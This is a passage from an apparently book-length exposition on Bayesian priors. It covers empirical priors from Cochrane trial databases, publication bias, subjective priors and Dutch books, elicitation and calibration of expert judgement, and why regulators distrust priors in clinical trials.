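Nobody observes the true signal-to-noise ratio of a single trial, but subtracting the known variance of the noise from the variance of the z-values gives the variance of the true ratios across trials. Van Zwet and his co-authors fitted the z-values with a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, then subtracted 1, the variance of the noise, from the variance of each. The third component, for example, has a standard deviation of 2.40 and so a variance of 5.76. Subtracting 1 leaves a variance of 4.76 for the signal, or a standard deviation of 2.18.

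| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 32% | 31% | 30% | 7% |
| Standard deviation of z-value | 1.19 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 5.65 |
| Standard deviation of signal-to-noise ratio | 0.64 | 1.38 | 2.18 | 5.56 |

The bottom row, with the shares, is the prior. It shows that most treatments have small effects compared with the noise in the trials that test them. The median signal-to-noise ratio, ignoring its sign, is 0.84. Researchers usually plan for a *power* of 80% or 90%, which is the probability of a significant result if the treatment has the effect they consider worthwhile. A power of 80% requires a ratio of 2.8. Against the true effects, the median power was only 13%, and about 88% of the trials fell short of 80%. Van Zwet and colleagues attribute most of this to the difficulty of finding good treatments, not to poor planning, since many of the treatments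 tested did less than people had hoped.

When power is low, a trial tends to reach significance only if chance exaggerates the effect. Among trials with a z-value of exactly 1.96, the median estimate is about 1.7 times as large as the true effect. Bayes' rule corrects for this by shrinking the estimate towards zero. Under a single normal prior, every estimate would keep the same fraction B of its size. Under a mixture the fraction depends on the result, because a large z-value probably came from one of the wider components. The published mixture implies these fractions:

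| z-value | Share of the estimate that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 1.96 | 63% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 90% |

If a drug appears to lower blood pressure by 9.8 points with a standard error of 5, its z-value is 1.96 and the shrunken estimate is about 6.2 points. A reduction of 30 points with the same standard error would shrink only to about 27. Because this prior can leave a sufficiently extreme result mostly unchanged, it avoids part of the problem with the overconfident normal prior for the kidney donor.

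The method assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio has the same distribution whatever the standard error, so, oddly, the prior for the effect itself becomes narrower as a trial becomes larger. Quadrupling the number of patients halves both the standard error and the range of effects that are plausible under the prior, even though the drug is the same. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, defend the assumption by arguing that researchers choose the size of a trial to suit the effect they expect. A study meant to detect a small benefit needs many patients, and ethics committees object to recruiting more than necessary. The defence is weaker for a trial whose size depended mainly on the budget or on how many patients were available.

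### Later uses of the same database

Van Zwet and Goodman widened the collection to 45,955 studies and asked what would happen if someone repeated a trial exactly. If the first trial had a p-value of 0.05, the repetition has a 29% chance of being significant in the same direction. A flat prior for the signal-to-noise ratio would make it 50%. To raise the chance to 80%, the second trial would need about 16 times as many patients. The first result still has a 93% probability of having the right sign, so a failed replication often has more to do with the size of the two trials than with the treatment.

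*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) presented the argument to clinicians in a medical journal, using 23,551 Cochrane trials. The title of a blog post about the paper, *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), includes the remark that it is "kind of irresponsible" to ignore thousands of earlier trials. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the person with a prior has to justify it. A further post, *Understanding p values* (2024), presents the choice as between two kinds of averaging. The classical p-value is calculated assuming that the treatment has no effect, while the Cochrane analysis averages over the effects that treatments have been found to have.

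Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, addressed a gap in the earlier work, which is that the same treatment can have different effects in different trials. Patients, doses and measurements differ, and a single trial gives no information about how much the effects vary. They used 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses of at least five trials each to estimate one prior for a treatment's average effect across similar trials and another for how much its effect varies between them. In standard deviations of the patients' outcomes, half of the average effects were smaller than 0.28, and the typical variation between trials was about 0.16, more than half that size.

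Suppose a single trial finds an effect of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.7. The priors reduce the estimate to 0.24 for the patients in that trial and to 0.17 for the average across similar trials. The probability that the treatment helps at all is 72% for the trial and 67% for the average.

The three authors tested the method on a simulated copy of the database in which they knew the true effects. Using the priors reduced the average squared error for the effect in a trial from 0.14 to 0.08, which is equivalent to having 71% more patients. For the average effect across similar trials, the reduction was equivalent to more than doubling the number of patients. The usual 95% intervals contained that average only 82% of the time, and 63% of the time when the trial was significant. With the priors, the figures were 93% and 94%.

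A simulation drawn from the estimated distributions is bound to favour a prior that nearly matches them. The researchers therefore also checked the real database, comparing each trial's estimate with the results of the other trials of the same treatment. The improvement in squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.16 in the simulation. This is better evidence, but it still concerns averages. When the true effect was large, the ordinary estimate was more accurate than the shrunken one, because a prior that suits most treatments will understate the effect of the rare treatment that works very well.

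Some priors come from more specialized counts. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) uses more than 3,000 Cochrane meta-analyses to study differences between subgroups, such as a drug helping women more than men. These differences tend to vary less from trial to trial than the overall effects do. In *Neurodevelopmental outcome in children with congenital cytomegalovirus infection*, researchers planning a review of children born with this common viral infection say they will take their main priors from Cochrane reviews of newborn babies. For yes-or-no outcomes, half of the prior probability lies on odds ratios between about 0.80 and 1.25, where 1 means no difference between the groups. They will repeat the analysis with priors from all fields of medicine to see whether the answer changes.

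### Trials that never reached the database

A prior counted from past trials is only as reliable as the records of those trials. If researchers publish successful trials and leave the others unpublished, the Cochrane trials are a selected sample of all trials. There are signs that this happens. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions*, which examined the psychiatric trials in the database, found that trials with too little power reported larger effects than trials with enough, as one would expect if small trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

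If trials with small z-values are missing, the remaining z-values are too spread out, and so is the prior calculated from them. A prior that is too wide shrinks new estimates too little. A complete record would probably make the Cochrane prior more sceptical about a new drug, so the missing trials are not a reason to think the current prior is too sceptical.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, tried to measure how much selection matters. They started with 326,060 z-values from the abstracts of medical papers. These values are plainly selected, since a graph of them has a deep hole in the middle, where the non-significant results should be. They discarded all values below 2.1 in absolute size and assumed that, above this cutoff, a result's chance of appearing in an abstract no longer depends on its size. They then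 used the shape of the remaining distribution to estimate the signal-to-noise ratios of all the studies. They estimated that significant results were between about 7 and 25 times as likely to appear in abstracts as non-significant ones.

For the Cochrane trials, the same method gave a range that includes 1, which would mean no selection, and extends to between 2 and 3. So the database may have some publication bias, but far less than abstracts do. Guarding against this bias means using only the 6,119 of 23,551 trials that lie above the line. This makes the intervals much wider, especially for small effects, where the method has to extrapolate from large ones. The assumption can also fail, for example if a researcher calculates twenty z-values and reports only the largest.

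One of their examples allows a rough comparison of the two populations. A trial of a hygiene programme against MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, reported that the programme cut the hazard of infection by 30%, with a z-value of −2.22. After correcting for selection, Chen and colleagues shrink the z-value to between −1.49 and −1.39. The four-part Cochrane mixture, with no correction, shrinks it to −1.46. Either way, the best estimate of the reduction is about 20%. The agreement is reassuring because the two collections have such different faults, although many of the same trials probably appear in both.

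### Whether an average trial resembles this one

Venn's problem would remain even without publication bias. Van Zwet and colleagues raised it themselves in 2020 and expected objections from both frequentists and Bayesians. A frequentist may refuse to treat a new trial as one more draw from a database of unrelated treatments. A Bayesian may say that prior knowledge includes much more than a very broad average. Both doubt *exchangeability*, the assumption that, before seeing the results, one would have no reason to expect this trial to differ from the others in any particular direction.

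The choice of trials makes a large difference. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, Van Zwet and Gelman (2020) used only the 178 trials in the Cochrane database that were described as phase 3 and compared a treatment with a placebo. Phase 3 trials are large, late-stage trials that usually follow promising earlier ones. Their signal-to-noise ratios are much larger in this group, so an estimate with a z-value of 1.96 is divided by only 1.15. The drug that seemed to lower blood pressure by 9.8 points would now be estimated to lower it by about 8.5, compared with 6.2 under the prior from all trials.

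Under Reichenbach's rule, the prior for a phase 3 trial against placebo should come from the 178, provided that they are enough for a reliable estimate. The difference also makes medical sense, because drugs that did nothing in earlier phases have mostly dropped out. But a company would also prefer this class because it shrinks the estimated effect less, and a regulator who wanted a stricter standard could cite the 23,747. Anyone can check the counts behind either prior, but counting cannot settle which prior applies, so a population-based prior reduces the room for argument without eliminating it. Choosing the class before the results are known, and repeating the analysis with a broader one, as the cytomegalovirus researchers plan to do, makes it harder to pick a class for the result it gives.

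The patients may differ as well as the treatments. Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026), in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, separate this problem from publication bias. Their method applies when a drug's measured advantage depends on how untreated patients fare, for instance because patients who recover without treatment leave the drug less to do. They take the average outcome of untreated patients from an outside source, such as a survey of people who would be eligible for the trials, and compare it with the control groups in published trials. The published effect then differs from the effect in the target population by

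β_C × (average control outcome in published trials − average control outcome in the target population),

where β_C is the change in the drug's effect for each unit of change in the control outcome. If β_C is 0.1 and the published control groups score 3 units higher than the target population, the published effect is too large by 0.3. Part of the 3 units may come from trials that were never published, and the rest from recruiting unusual patients. The correction depends on the quality of the outside source, so it replaces an assumption about the trials with one about the survey.

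Van Zwet and his co-authors answer the charge of irrelevance in two ways. In 2020 they offered the Cochrane prior as a benchmark for comparison with other analyses. Someone with good reason to be more optimistic than usual about a treatment can take the resulting probability of success as a lower bound, and someone with good reason to be more pessimistic can take it as an upper bound. Van Zwet and Goodman go further and hold that anyone who departs from the average must justify doing so. Special information about a trial may justify a different prior, but it would have to come from high-quality evidence for others to accept it.

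Van Zwet and colleagues are more cautious in their 2025 paper on single trials. The 72% probability that the treatment in their example helps is correct for a trial picked at random from the database, but they point out that nobody picks the trial they care about at random. Applying the 72% to a particular trial ignores everything that distinguishes it, such as what is known about how the drug works or how well it did in animals. No database of past trials records whether or how much such knowledge should change the number, so the prior then depends on the judgement of people who know the field.

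## Priors taken from personal judgement

A pharmacologist who knows how a new drug works may have good reason to think it more promising than the average treatment in the Cochrane database. To use that opinion in Bayes' rule, someone has to turn it into a number. In 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the bets a person would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently, and in 1954 the American statistician L. J. Savage built a theory of statistics on it.

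### Beliefs as betting rates

Suppose a doctor would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if a patient makes a full recovery, and would sell it for anything above 30 cents. Her degree of belief in a full recovery is then 0.30. The stakes should be small, because people treat a bet of their life savings differently from a bet of a dollar.

Now suppose she prices two more tickets on the same patient, at 20 cents for a partial recovery and 60 cents for a recovery of either kind. A bookmaker sells her the third ticket for 60 cents and buys the first two from her for 50 cents. She has paid out 10 cents overall, and nothing that happens to the patient will return it:

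| Outcome | Ticket she bought | Tickets she sold | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Partial recovery | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| No recovery | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to make one against anyone whose prices break a rule of probability. The doctor broke the rule that the probability of getting either of two incompatible outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. A second theorem, from 1955, is the converse. If prices obey the rules, nobody can make a Dutch book against them from a finite set of bets. De Finetti called such prices *coherent*.

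The doctor could refuse to bet. The bookmaker could also take the other side of all three bets and hand her a guaranteed profit, which Hájek calls a "Czech book". So the argument can't rest on the claim that incoherent people lose money. Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and that version of the argument is harder to rebut. The first two tickets together pay the same as the third, yet the doctor values the pair at 50 cents and the third at 60 cents.

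The American philosopher David Lewis devised a similar argument about changes of belief. Suppose a man accepts the figures for the physicist's twins but announces that he will keep the probability of identical twins at one third even if the scan shows two boys. Those figures make the probability of identical twins one half given two boys. Before the scan he will therefore pay $9 for a ticket that pays $18 if the twins are identical boys and nothing if they are fraternal boys. The ticket refunds his $9 if the twins are not two boys. He will also pay $1 for a second ticket that pays $3 if there are two boys, since he gives that a probability of one third. If the scan shows two boys, he collects $3 on the second ticket and sells back the first for $6, which is what he now thinks it is worth. If it doesn't, he gets his $9 back and the second ticket pays nothing. In both cases he has paid $10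 and received $9, so he loses $1.

The bookmaker has to know the man's policy in advance, so this argument counts only against people who commit to some rule other than Bayes' rule. It doesn't apply to someone who reads the scan and changes their mind for a reason they had not foreseen.

Coherence is also too strict in requiring a probability of 1 for every logical truth, because a careful person may reasonably doubt a long proof that happens to be correct. Yet it places very little restriction on other probabilities. Someone who gives identical twins a probability of 0.95 is coherent as long as they give fraternal twins 0.05.

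### Tea and telepathy

Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), defends subjective priors with two imaginary experiments. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she correctly identifies nine of ten cups. Harry says he can foresee coin tosses by extrasensory perception, and he correctly predicts nine of ten tosses. The p-value is 0.011 for both, which is the probability that someone guessing would do at least this well. Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan and unconvinced by Harry.

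Bayes' rule can express the difference. If people who are not guessing have success rates spread evenly between 50% and 100%, they are about 18.5 times as likely as a guesser to get nine answers out of ten right. This likelihood ratio raises a prior probability of 50% for Joan's claim to about 95%, and a prior probability of one in a million for Harry's claim to about one in 54,000. A frequentist can also demand a smaller p-value from Harry, but deciding how much smaller requires a judgement about ESP.

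Goldstein thought the contrast was obvious until he realized that some of his students found it perfectly reasonable that Harry had ESP. Explicit priors at least let him and the students see that they disagree about ESP rather than about the ten tosses.

Savage argued in the lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) that subjective probability makes statistics *less* subjective. A frequentist has to choose among many procedures with different error rates, and everyone admits that this choice depends on judgement. Coherence requires a Bayesian's judgements to be consistent with one another, which leaves the Bayesian less freedom than the frequentist.

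### Asking experts for their priors

Savage admitted that the odds people state have two serious defects, vagueness and a temptation to dishonesty. He compared stating odds to naming the lowest price you would accept for your car, which is hard to do exactly and, once someone has made a generous offer, even harder to do honestly.

*Scoring rules* deal with the dishonesty. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed penalizing a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster's real degree of belief is p, the penalty she expects is

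p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Without the square, the rule would reward exaggeration, because she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty. However, nobody can apply the penalty until the truth is known, and it has little effect on an expert who has much more to gain from the decision the forecast will influence.

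Structured interviews turn experts' vague judgements into a prior distribution. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed one widely used protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). A facilitator first gives the experts a summary of the existing evidence and trains them in expressing uncertainty. Each expert then privately states a plausible range for the unknown quantity, a median, and other quantiles. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers, and the experts discuss why theirs differ. Finally, they agree on one distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

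Suppose an expert is estimating the share of patients who will respond to a drug. Her median is 60%, and she gives a 5% probability to a share below 40% and 5% to a share above 80%. A beta(9, 6) distribution fits these answers closely. It also implies a 50% chance that the share is between about 52% and 69%. The facilitator can ask whether she agrees, and she can revise her answers if not.

SHELF produces a single prior through discussion. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, instead tests experts by asking them for ranges on questions in their own field whose answers he knows or will soon learn. He then gives more weight to those who do well.

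### How well calibrated experts are

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various quantities, most of them almanac statistics. In one set of 1,000 ranges, 426 missed the true value, whereas calibrated students would have missed about 20. Other groups answered one set of questions, saw their results and then answered a second set. Their rate of misses fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the 2% expected with good calibration.

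Those students were not answering questions about their own subject. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the American psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on roughly 28,000 predictions he had collected from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

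Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used Cooke's method. In these studies, 320 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. About seven in ten of the experts had a pattern of hits and misses that a calibrated person would produce less than 5% of the time. Combining the experts' answers generally worked better when they were weighted by the experts' test results than when they were weighted equally.

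Weather forecasters do much better. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked American forecasters for ranges that had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the next day's high or low temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the true temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges did so 73% of the time. These forecasters made similar predictions every day and learned the answer the next morning. A specialist who predicts the effect of a new drug may wait years for an answer and see only a few in a career, so there is less reason to trust that specialist's 95% ranges.

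In *Coherence and calibration* (2006), Draper accepts that all Bayesian work is subjective and concludes that it needs calibration as well as coherence. The Dutch book argument justifies only coherence, and an expert can be coherent even if the true value falls outside their 98% ranges a third of the time.

### When opinions merge

If coherence permits almost any prior, two rational people can look at the same data and disagree. According to Bandyopadhyay and Brittan's *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (2010), those who regard coherence as enough for rationality typically reply that such people's opinions will converge over time. Savage thought the objectivity of science came from this tendency of evidence to bring different opinions closer together.

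His best example is weighing a potato. Beforehand, you could not state an exact prior for its weight. You then weigh it on a balance with a standard error of 1 gram and get 174.3 grams. Your posterior, like almost everyone else's, will be very close to a normal distribution centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram. This requires your prior to be nearly flat within a few grams of 174.3 and not enormously higher anywhere else. If you weighed what was probably the same potato yesterday and got 170 grams, your prior has a sharp peak at 170 and the second condition fails.

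David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events are possible, and both apply Bayes' rule to the same growing series of observations, then by their own probabilities both can be certain that their predictions about the rest of the series will become almost identical. Their agreement must extend to events that depend on the whole infinite series. Suppose one person is sure that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another is sure that the probability is 0.6. Both regard any finite run of tosses as possible, but they disagree about which long-run frequencies are possible, and their predictions will never merge.

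The theorem also gives no date by which people will agree. Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play*, remark that subjective Bayesians leave the interval unspecified when they say that priors "wash out". Suppose a study gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a treatment. The table shows the probability that the treatment works for three people with different prior odds, after one, two and three independent studies of this strength:

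| Prior odds | Before | One study | Two studies | Three studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 1:99 | 1% | 17% | 80% | 98.8% |
| 1:9,999 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 44% |

The first study widens the gap between the first two people from 49 to 78 percentage points. After three studies they almost agree, but the third person is still undecided. Savage acknowledged that the convergence is not uniform, meaning that some prior would leave a person unconvinced however strong the evidence. Weighing the potato is a favourable case because an accurate balance overwhelms any ordinary prior, whereas people have to make many important decisions after one or two studies.

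Even unlimited data may not settle whether Harry has ESP. Goldstein points out that a careful analysis of Harry's results must allow for cheating or a flawed experiment. Suppose a sceptic gives ESP a probability of one in a million and a trick one in a thousand, while a believer gives ESP one in ten and a trick one in a thousand. If ESP and a trick would produce the same successes, further tosses cannot change either person's odds between them. After a long run of successes, both people will expect Harry to do well on the next toss, as the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies. But the sceptic will be 99.9% sure that it is a trick, and the believer will be 99% sure that it is ESP. To resolve their disagreement, they need a different experiment, such as one in which Harry never goes near the coin.

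### How much data a prior claims to hold

Overconfident experts do more harm than experts who merely disagree, because it takes a lot of data to correct a narrow prior. Greenland, building on the work of the British statistician I. J. Good, tests such a prior by converting it into the data that would justify it and asking whether anyone has seen that much data.

The expert who expected about 60% of patients to respond has a beta(9, 6) prior. Someone who started with a flat prior and then saw 8 of 13 patients respond would have the same distribution, so her prior is equivalent to 13 patients' worth of experience. A specialist in the field might well have that much. Suppose a bolder colleague is 90% sure that the share lies between 55% and 65%. His range is a quarter as wide as hers, which makes his prior equivalent to experience with more than 250 patients. If nobody has yet treated 250 patients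 with the drug or something very similar, he has no apparent basis for being so confident.

The same test works for comparisons between two groups. Imagine a trial with two equally large groups in which the outcome, such as death, is rare and happens A times in each group. The logarithm of the relative risk then has a variance of about 2/A. A normal prior for that logarithm that puts 95% of its probability on relative risks between 1/r and r is therefore worth a trial with

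A = 2 × (1.96 / ln r)²

deaths in each group.

| 95% prior range for the relative risk | Equivalent deaths in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 16 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 154 |

The last range carries as much weight as data with 308 deaths, which may surprise people who regard it as a modest opinion. Greenland says that strong priors in medicine can amount to a claim on "a volume of data that does not exist". He would give priors little weight unless they come from statistical observations, such as surveys or laboratory measurements. He adds that when researchers weaken their priors accordingly, the combined evidence is often too weak to distinguish between the effects they care about, a conclusion some of his colleagues dislike.

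Greenland's test works well against overconfidence because it turns a dispute about someone's character into a question about patients. It does much less against bias. An expert who gives a suitably wide range can still centre it in the wrong place, and 13 imaginary patients with an unrealistic response rate will pull the estimate the wrong way. The test may also undervalue knowledge that does not come from counting cases, such as an understanding of why a drug cannot reach the brain.

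### Models as priors

Many scientists object to subjective priors because they think personal opinion should have no place in a scientific result. The British statistician George Box replied in 1980 that scientific results already depend on opinion. In a passage that Greenland quotes, he argued that nobody can logically separate a model's assumptions from the prior distribution of its parameters. Traditional statistics also relies on prior knowledge, but it allows for only two states of mind, "complete certainty or complete uncertainty".

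Greenland's examples come from epidemiology. Studies of diet usually calculate people's nutrient intake from what they eat and then relate disease to the nutrients. This assumes that a food has no effect beyond its calculated nutrients. In Bayesian terms, that is a prior with all its probability on zero additional effect, and hardly anyone would defend it. Greenland thinks the resulting overconfidence may explain why their findings have so often failed in clinical trials.

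Models that simply add up the effects of several factors make many such assumptions. With ten factors, there are 1,013 possible interactions between two or more of them, and an additive model sets every one to zero. This may do little harm to an estimate of the average effect in a population, but it can be deadly when a doctor uses the model to predict the risk for a patient who takes two drugs that interact badly. A prior that makes large interactions improbable, without ruling them out, would be less dogmatic than the standard model.

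A critic can answer that priors and models still differ in practice. Savage himself observed that everyone involved in an experiment may agree on the model, but that the prior is usually "conspicuously personal and vague". Data can also reveal a bad model, as when one of 15 measurements lies far from the rest. Greenland replies that studies are rarely large enough to reveal every important error, and that in observational research the study's data cannot test some assumptions at all, such as the assumption that no unmeasured difference between the groups explains the result.

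Box's argument refutes the claim that a standard analysis contains no opinion. It does not make every prior acceptable, because an assumption that a whole field shares and can partly test has better support than one person's hunch.

In *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*, Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist methods, revives another objection from Fisher. She asks why anyone would want priors if they let background beliefs influence the assessment of a hypothesis, and why anyone would need them if statisticians design them to have hardly any influence. Gelman answered in the comments that his own priors lie between the two. He uses weak information as a "soft constraint" that steers a model away from values nobody takes seriously. He thinks a prior sometimes, but not always, approximates a rational belief.

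### Whether the prior is really anyone's belief

In *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* (Senn, 2012), Stephen Senn accepts that subjective Bayesian methods can be useful but argues that few people who praise the theory apply it in practice. One of his examples is a 2005 article that recommended Bayesian methods for their philosophical advantages, then tried thirteen priors for how much a treatment's effect varies between trials. Senn argues that none of the thirteen could have represented what the article's authors believed, because all of them ignored the size of the effect, and a treatment with a large effect is much more likely to have effects that vary widely.

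He proposes two tests for anyone who claims to be a subjective Bayesian. The first is to produce a meta-analysis from a single trial, using beliefs in place of the missing data about variation between trials. Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman have since shown that such an analysis is possible, but they took their priors from thousands of earlier trials, not from anyone's beliefs. The second, harder test is that no conceivable result may make the analyst wish for a different prior, because a prior that someone would abandon after some results was never their real belief. By this standard, a strict subjective Bayesian may never start again with a new prior after seeing the results.

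Senn also finds it odd that a statistician trusts a client to state a prior but not a posterior. Mathematically, the statistician could just as well show the client the data, ask for the posterior and work backwards to the prior. Gelman, in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics: my reactions to Senn* (2012), agrees that people who could really write down a prior they believed in might as well look at the data and write down the posterior.

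However, there is a good practical reason to ask people for their prior, because they are bad at calculating the posterior from it. Shetty and colleagues describe an X-ray test for tuberculosis that is positive for 73% of people with the disease and about 3% of people without it. A survey had found 9.3 cases per 100,000 people. A doctor who knows all these figures may still be shocked that only 239 out of 100,000 positive results come from people with tuberculosis. Although her prior is reliable, she would probably get the posterior wrong if she estimated it unaided.

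Goldstein reports a similar case from industry. Experienced software testers know how programs tend to fail, but they cannot work out in their heads what the result of one test implies about hundreds of others. Working with the telecommunications company BT, Goldstein's group turned the testers' beliefs into a network of linked probabilities and used a computer to choose the tests. Eight tests chosen this way were more efficient than 233 that the testers had designed, and the network also produced tests for parts of the program that the team had missed. This is strong support for using judgement where the people who supply it want the right answer and can soon see whether they got it, neither of which is true of a public dispute about a drug.

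For scientific disputes, Goldstein recommends reporting the posterior for every prior that informed people might reasonably hold. He would call a case proven if the evidence should convince all of them. This can take a lot of evidence. If reasonable prior odds run from 1:1 to 1:99, bringing everyone to a posterior probability of at least 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 1,881. A ratio of 20 leaves them between 17% and 95%. Someone also has to decide which priors are reasonable, and people who disagree about the treatment will probably disagree about that too.

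Goldstein largely concedes Senn's point about practice. He cannot remember a Bayesian analysis of any complexity that followed the official procedure from beginning to end, because analysts read, think and notice new things while the data come in. He therefore treats Bayes' rule as a *model* of how beliefs change. Under a weak assumption about a person's preferences over time, he shows that

later probability of A = probability of A given the data + R,

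where R is a remainder that the person expects to average zero. The calculation forecasts what the analyst will think, and R covers everything the calculation left out. On this account a prior does not have to be a complete record of someone's beliefs, but nobody is obliged to accept the posterior as the last word either.

### Testing a prior against data

Gelman and Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), go further and drop the idea that a prior has to state a belief. They treat the prior as part of the model, which they think statisticians should try to refute. In the theory they criticize, an ideal Bayesian agent is certain that one of the listed possibilities is exactly true and can only move probability between them, whereas scientists know that all their models are wrong in some way. Gelman and Shalizi have met Bayesians who refused to check their models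 because they considered subjective models untestable by definition.

Their alternative is to fit the model, simulate data from it and check whether the simulations resemble the real data. They illustrate this with their work on income and voting in the United States. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income differ between states, they found that rich and poor voters were much further apart in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they added ethnic groups, found that the new model failed too, and had to extend it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

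Box had proposed a check that applies directly to priors. It compares the data with what the prior and the probability model together predicted. The doctor in the earlier example was sure that the kidney donor's score was −1.46, give or take 0.1. If the doctor were right, results from a short test with a standard error of 1 would center on −1.46 with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1. The donor scored 0.54, which is about two standard deviations away, and a difference that large would occur about 5% of the time. If the donor had averaged 0.54 over four tests, the difference would have been almost four standard deviations, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The more modest prior, with a standard deviation of 2, passes the check easily in both cases.

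Such a check is a p-value, so it brings a frequentist tool into a Bayesian analysis. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman regards his own philosophy as close to Mayo's, although she opposes Bayesian methods. The check also breaks Senn's second rule, because its purpose is to find out whether to change the prior. Breaking the rule is a problem only for someone who insists that the prior was a true belief.

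The more serious limitation is that a check needs enough data to work. A single short test barely raised suspicion about the doctor's absurd confidence, so it could not have exposed a prior that was only moderately too optimistic. A prior also influences the result most when there are too few data to test it.

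## Why subjective priors are distrusted in clinical trials

The software testers at BT and their employer both wanted to find faults, but the people involved in a drug trial have more varied interests. A company that has spent years on a drug gains a great deal if a regulator approves it. The doctors who would prescribe it have seen other promising drugs fail and need not share the company's hopes. The regulator has to hold every applicant to the same standard.

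All of these difficulties came up when *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) proposed ways of using priors in medicine. More than forty comments appeared with the paper. Susan Ellenberg of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that companies are enthusiastic by the time they reach their final trials, and that a more enthusiastic prior makes it easier to reach a high posterior probability of benefit. Douglas Altman, a medical statistician, suspected that doctors would exaggerate their hopes once they understood how their opinions affected the result.

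Honest opinions can also be too hopeful. In 1986, the organizers of a British trial asked 26 surgeons what they expected from a more aggressive operation for stomach cancer. The surgeons expected it to raise five-year survival from 20% to 33%. In 1993, before seeing any survival results from the trial, they answered the same questions and expected a rise from 27% to 35%. The expected gain had fallen from 13 percentage points to 8. Peter Fayers, who reported this, calculated that the trial would need 1,200 patients to detect the smaller gain, rather than the 400 needed for the larger one.

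A regulator's own prior would cause different complaints. If two companies submitted identical results and the regulator approved only one drug because its experts had higher hopes for it, the other company would have an obvious grievance. Jay Herson thought companies that offered several priors would fear the regulator picking the least favourable one. The British medical statistician Peter Armitage thought a firm could fairly object if general scepticism counted against its apparently effective drug. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that a regulator is a public watchdog, that companies already expect it to be sceptical, and that the degree of scepticism would be no more arbitrary than the 5% significance level. The FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in 2026, but a company that wants to use a prior must still persuade the agency to accept it.

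An analysis without a prior also requires some trust. Greenland (2010), in *The Need for Syncretism in Applied Statistics*, notes that even the simplest analysis of a randomized trial assumes that the randomization was fair and that the patients exist, and cases of fraud show that these assumptions are sometimes false. But an inspector can look for such fraud in hospital records, while nobody can verify that a company's experts really hold the opinions they state.

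### A single dose at p = 0.07

Efron uses a trial with three groups to illustrate how strongly regulators prefer direct evidence. One group receives a placebo, one a single dose of a new drug and one a double dose. The double dose does much better than the placebo, but the comparison of the single dose with the placebo has a p-value of 0.07. According to Efron, the FDA will not approve the single dose on these results, because that dose has to be proven effective by itself. He thinks further testing would very likely show that it works.

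Suppose the double dose has a z-value of 3.5. The single dose's p-value of 0.07 corresponds to a z-value of 1.81, which with a flat prior gives a 96.5% probability that it helps. A p-value of 0.05 would have given 97.5%, so the single dose misses the usual standard by only one percentage point.

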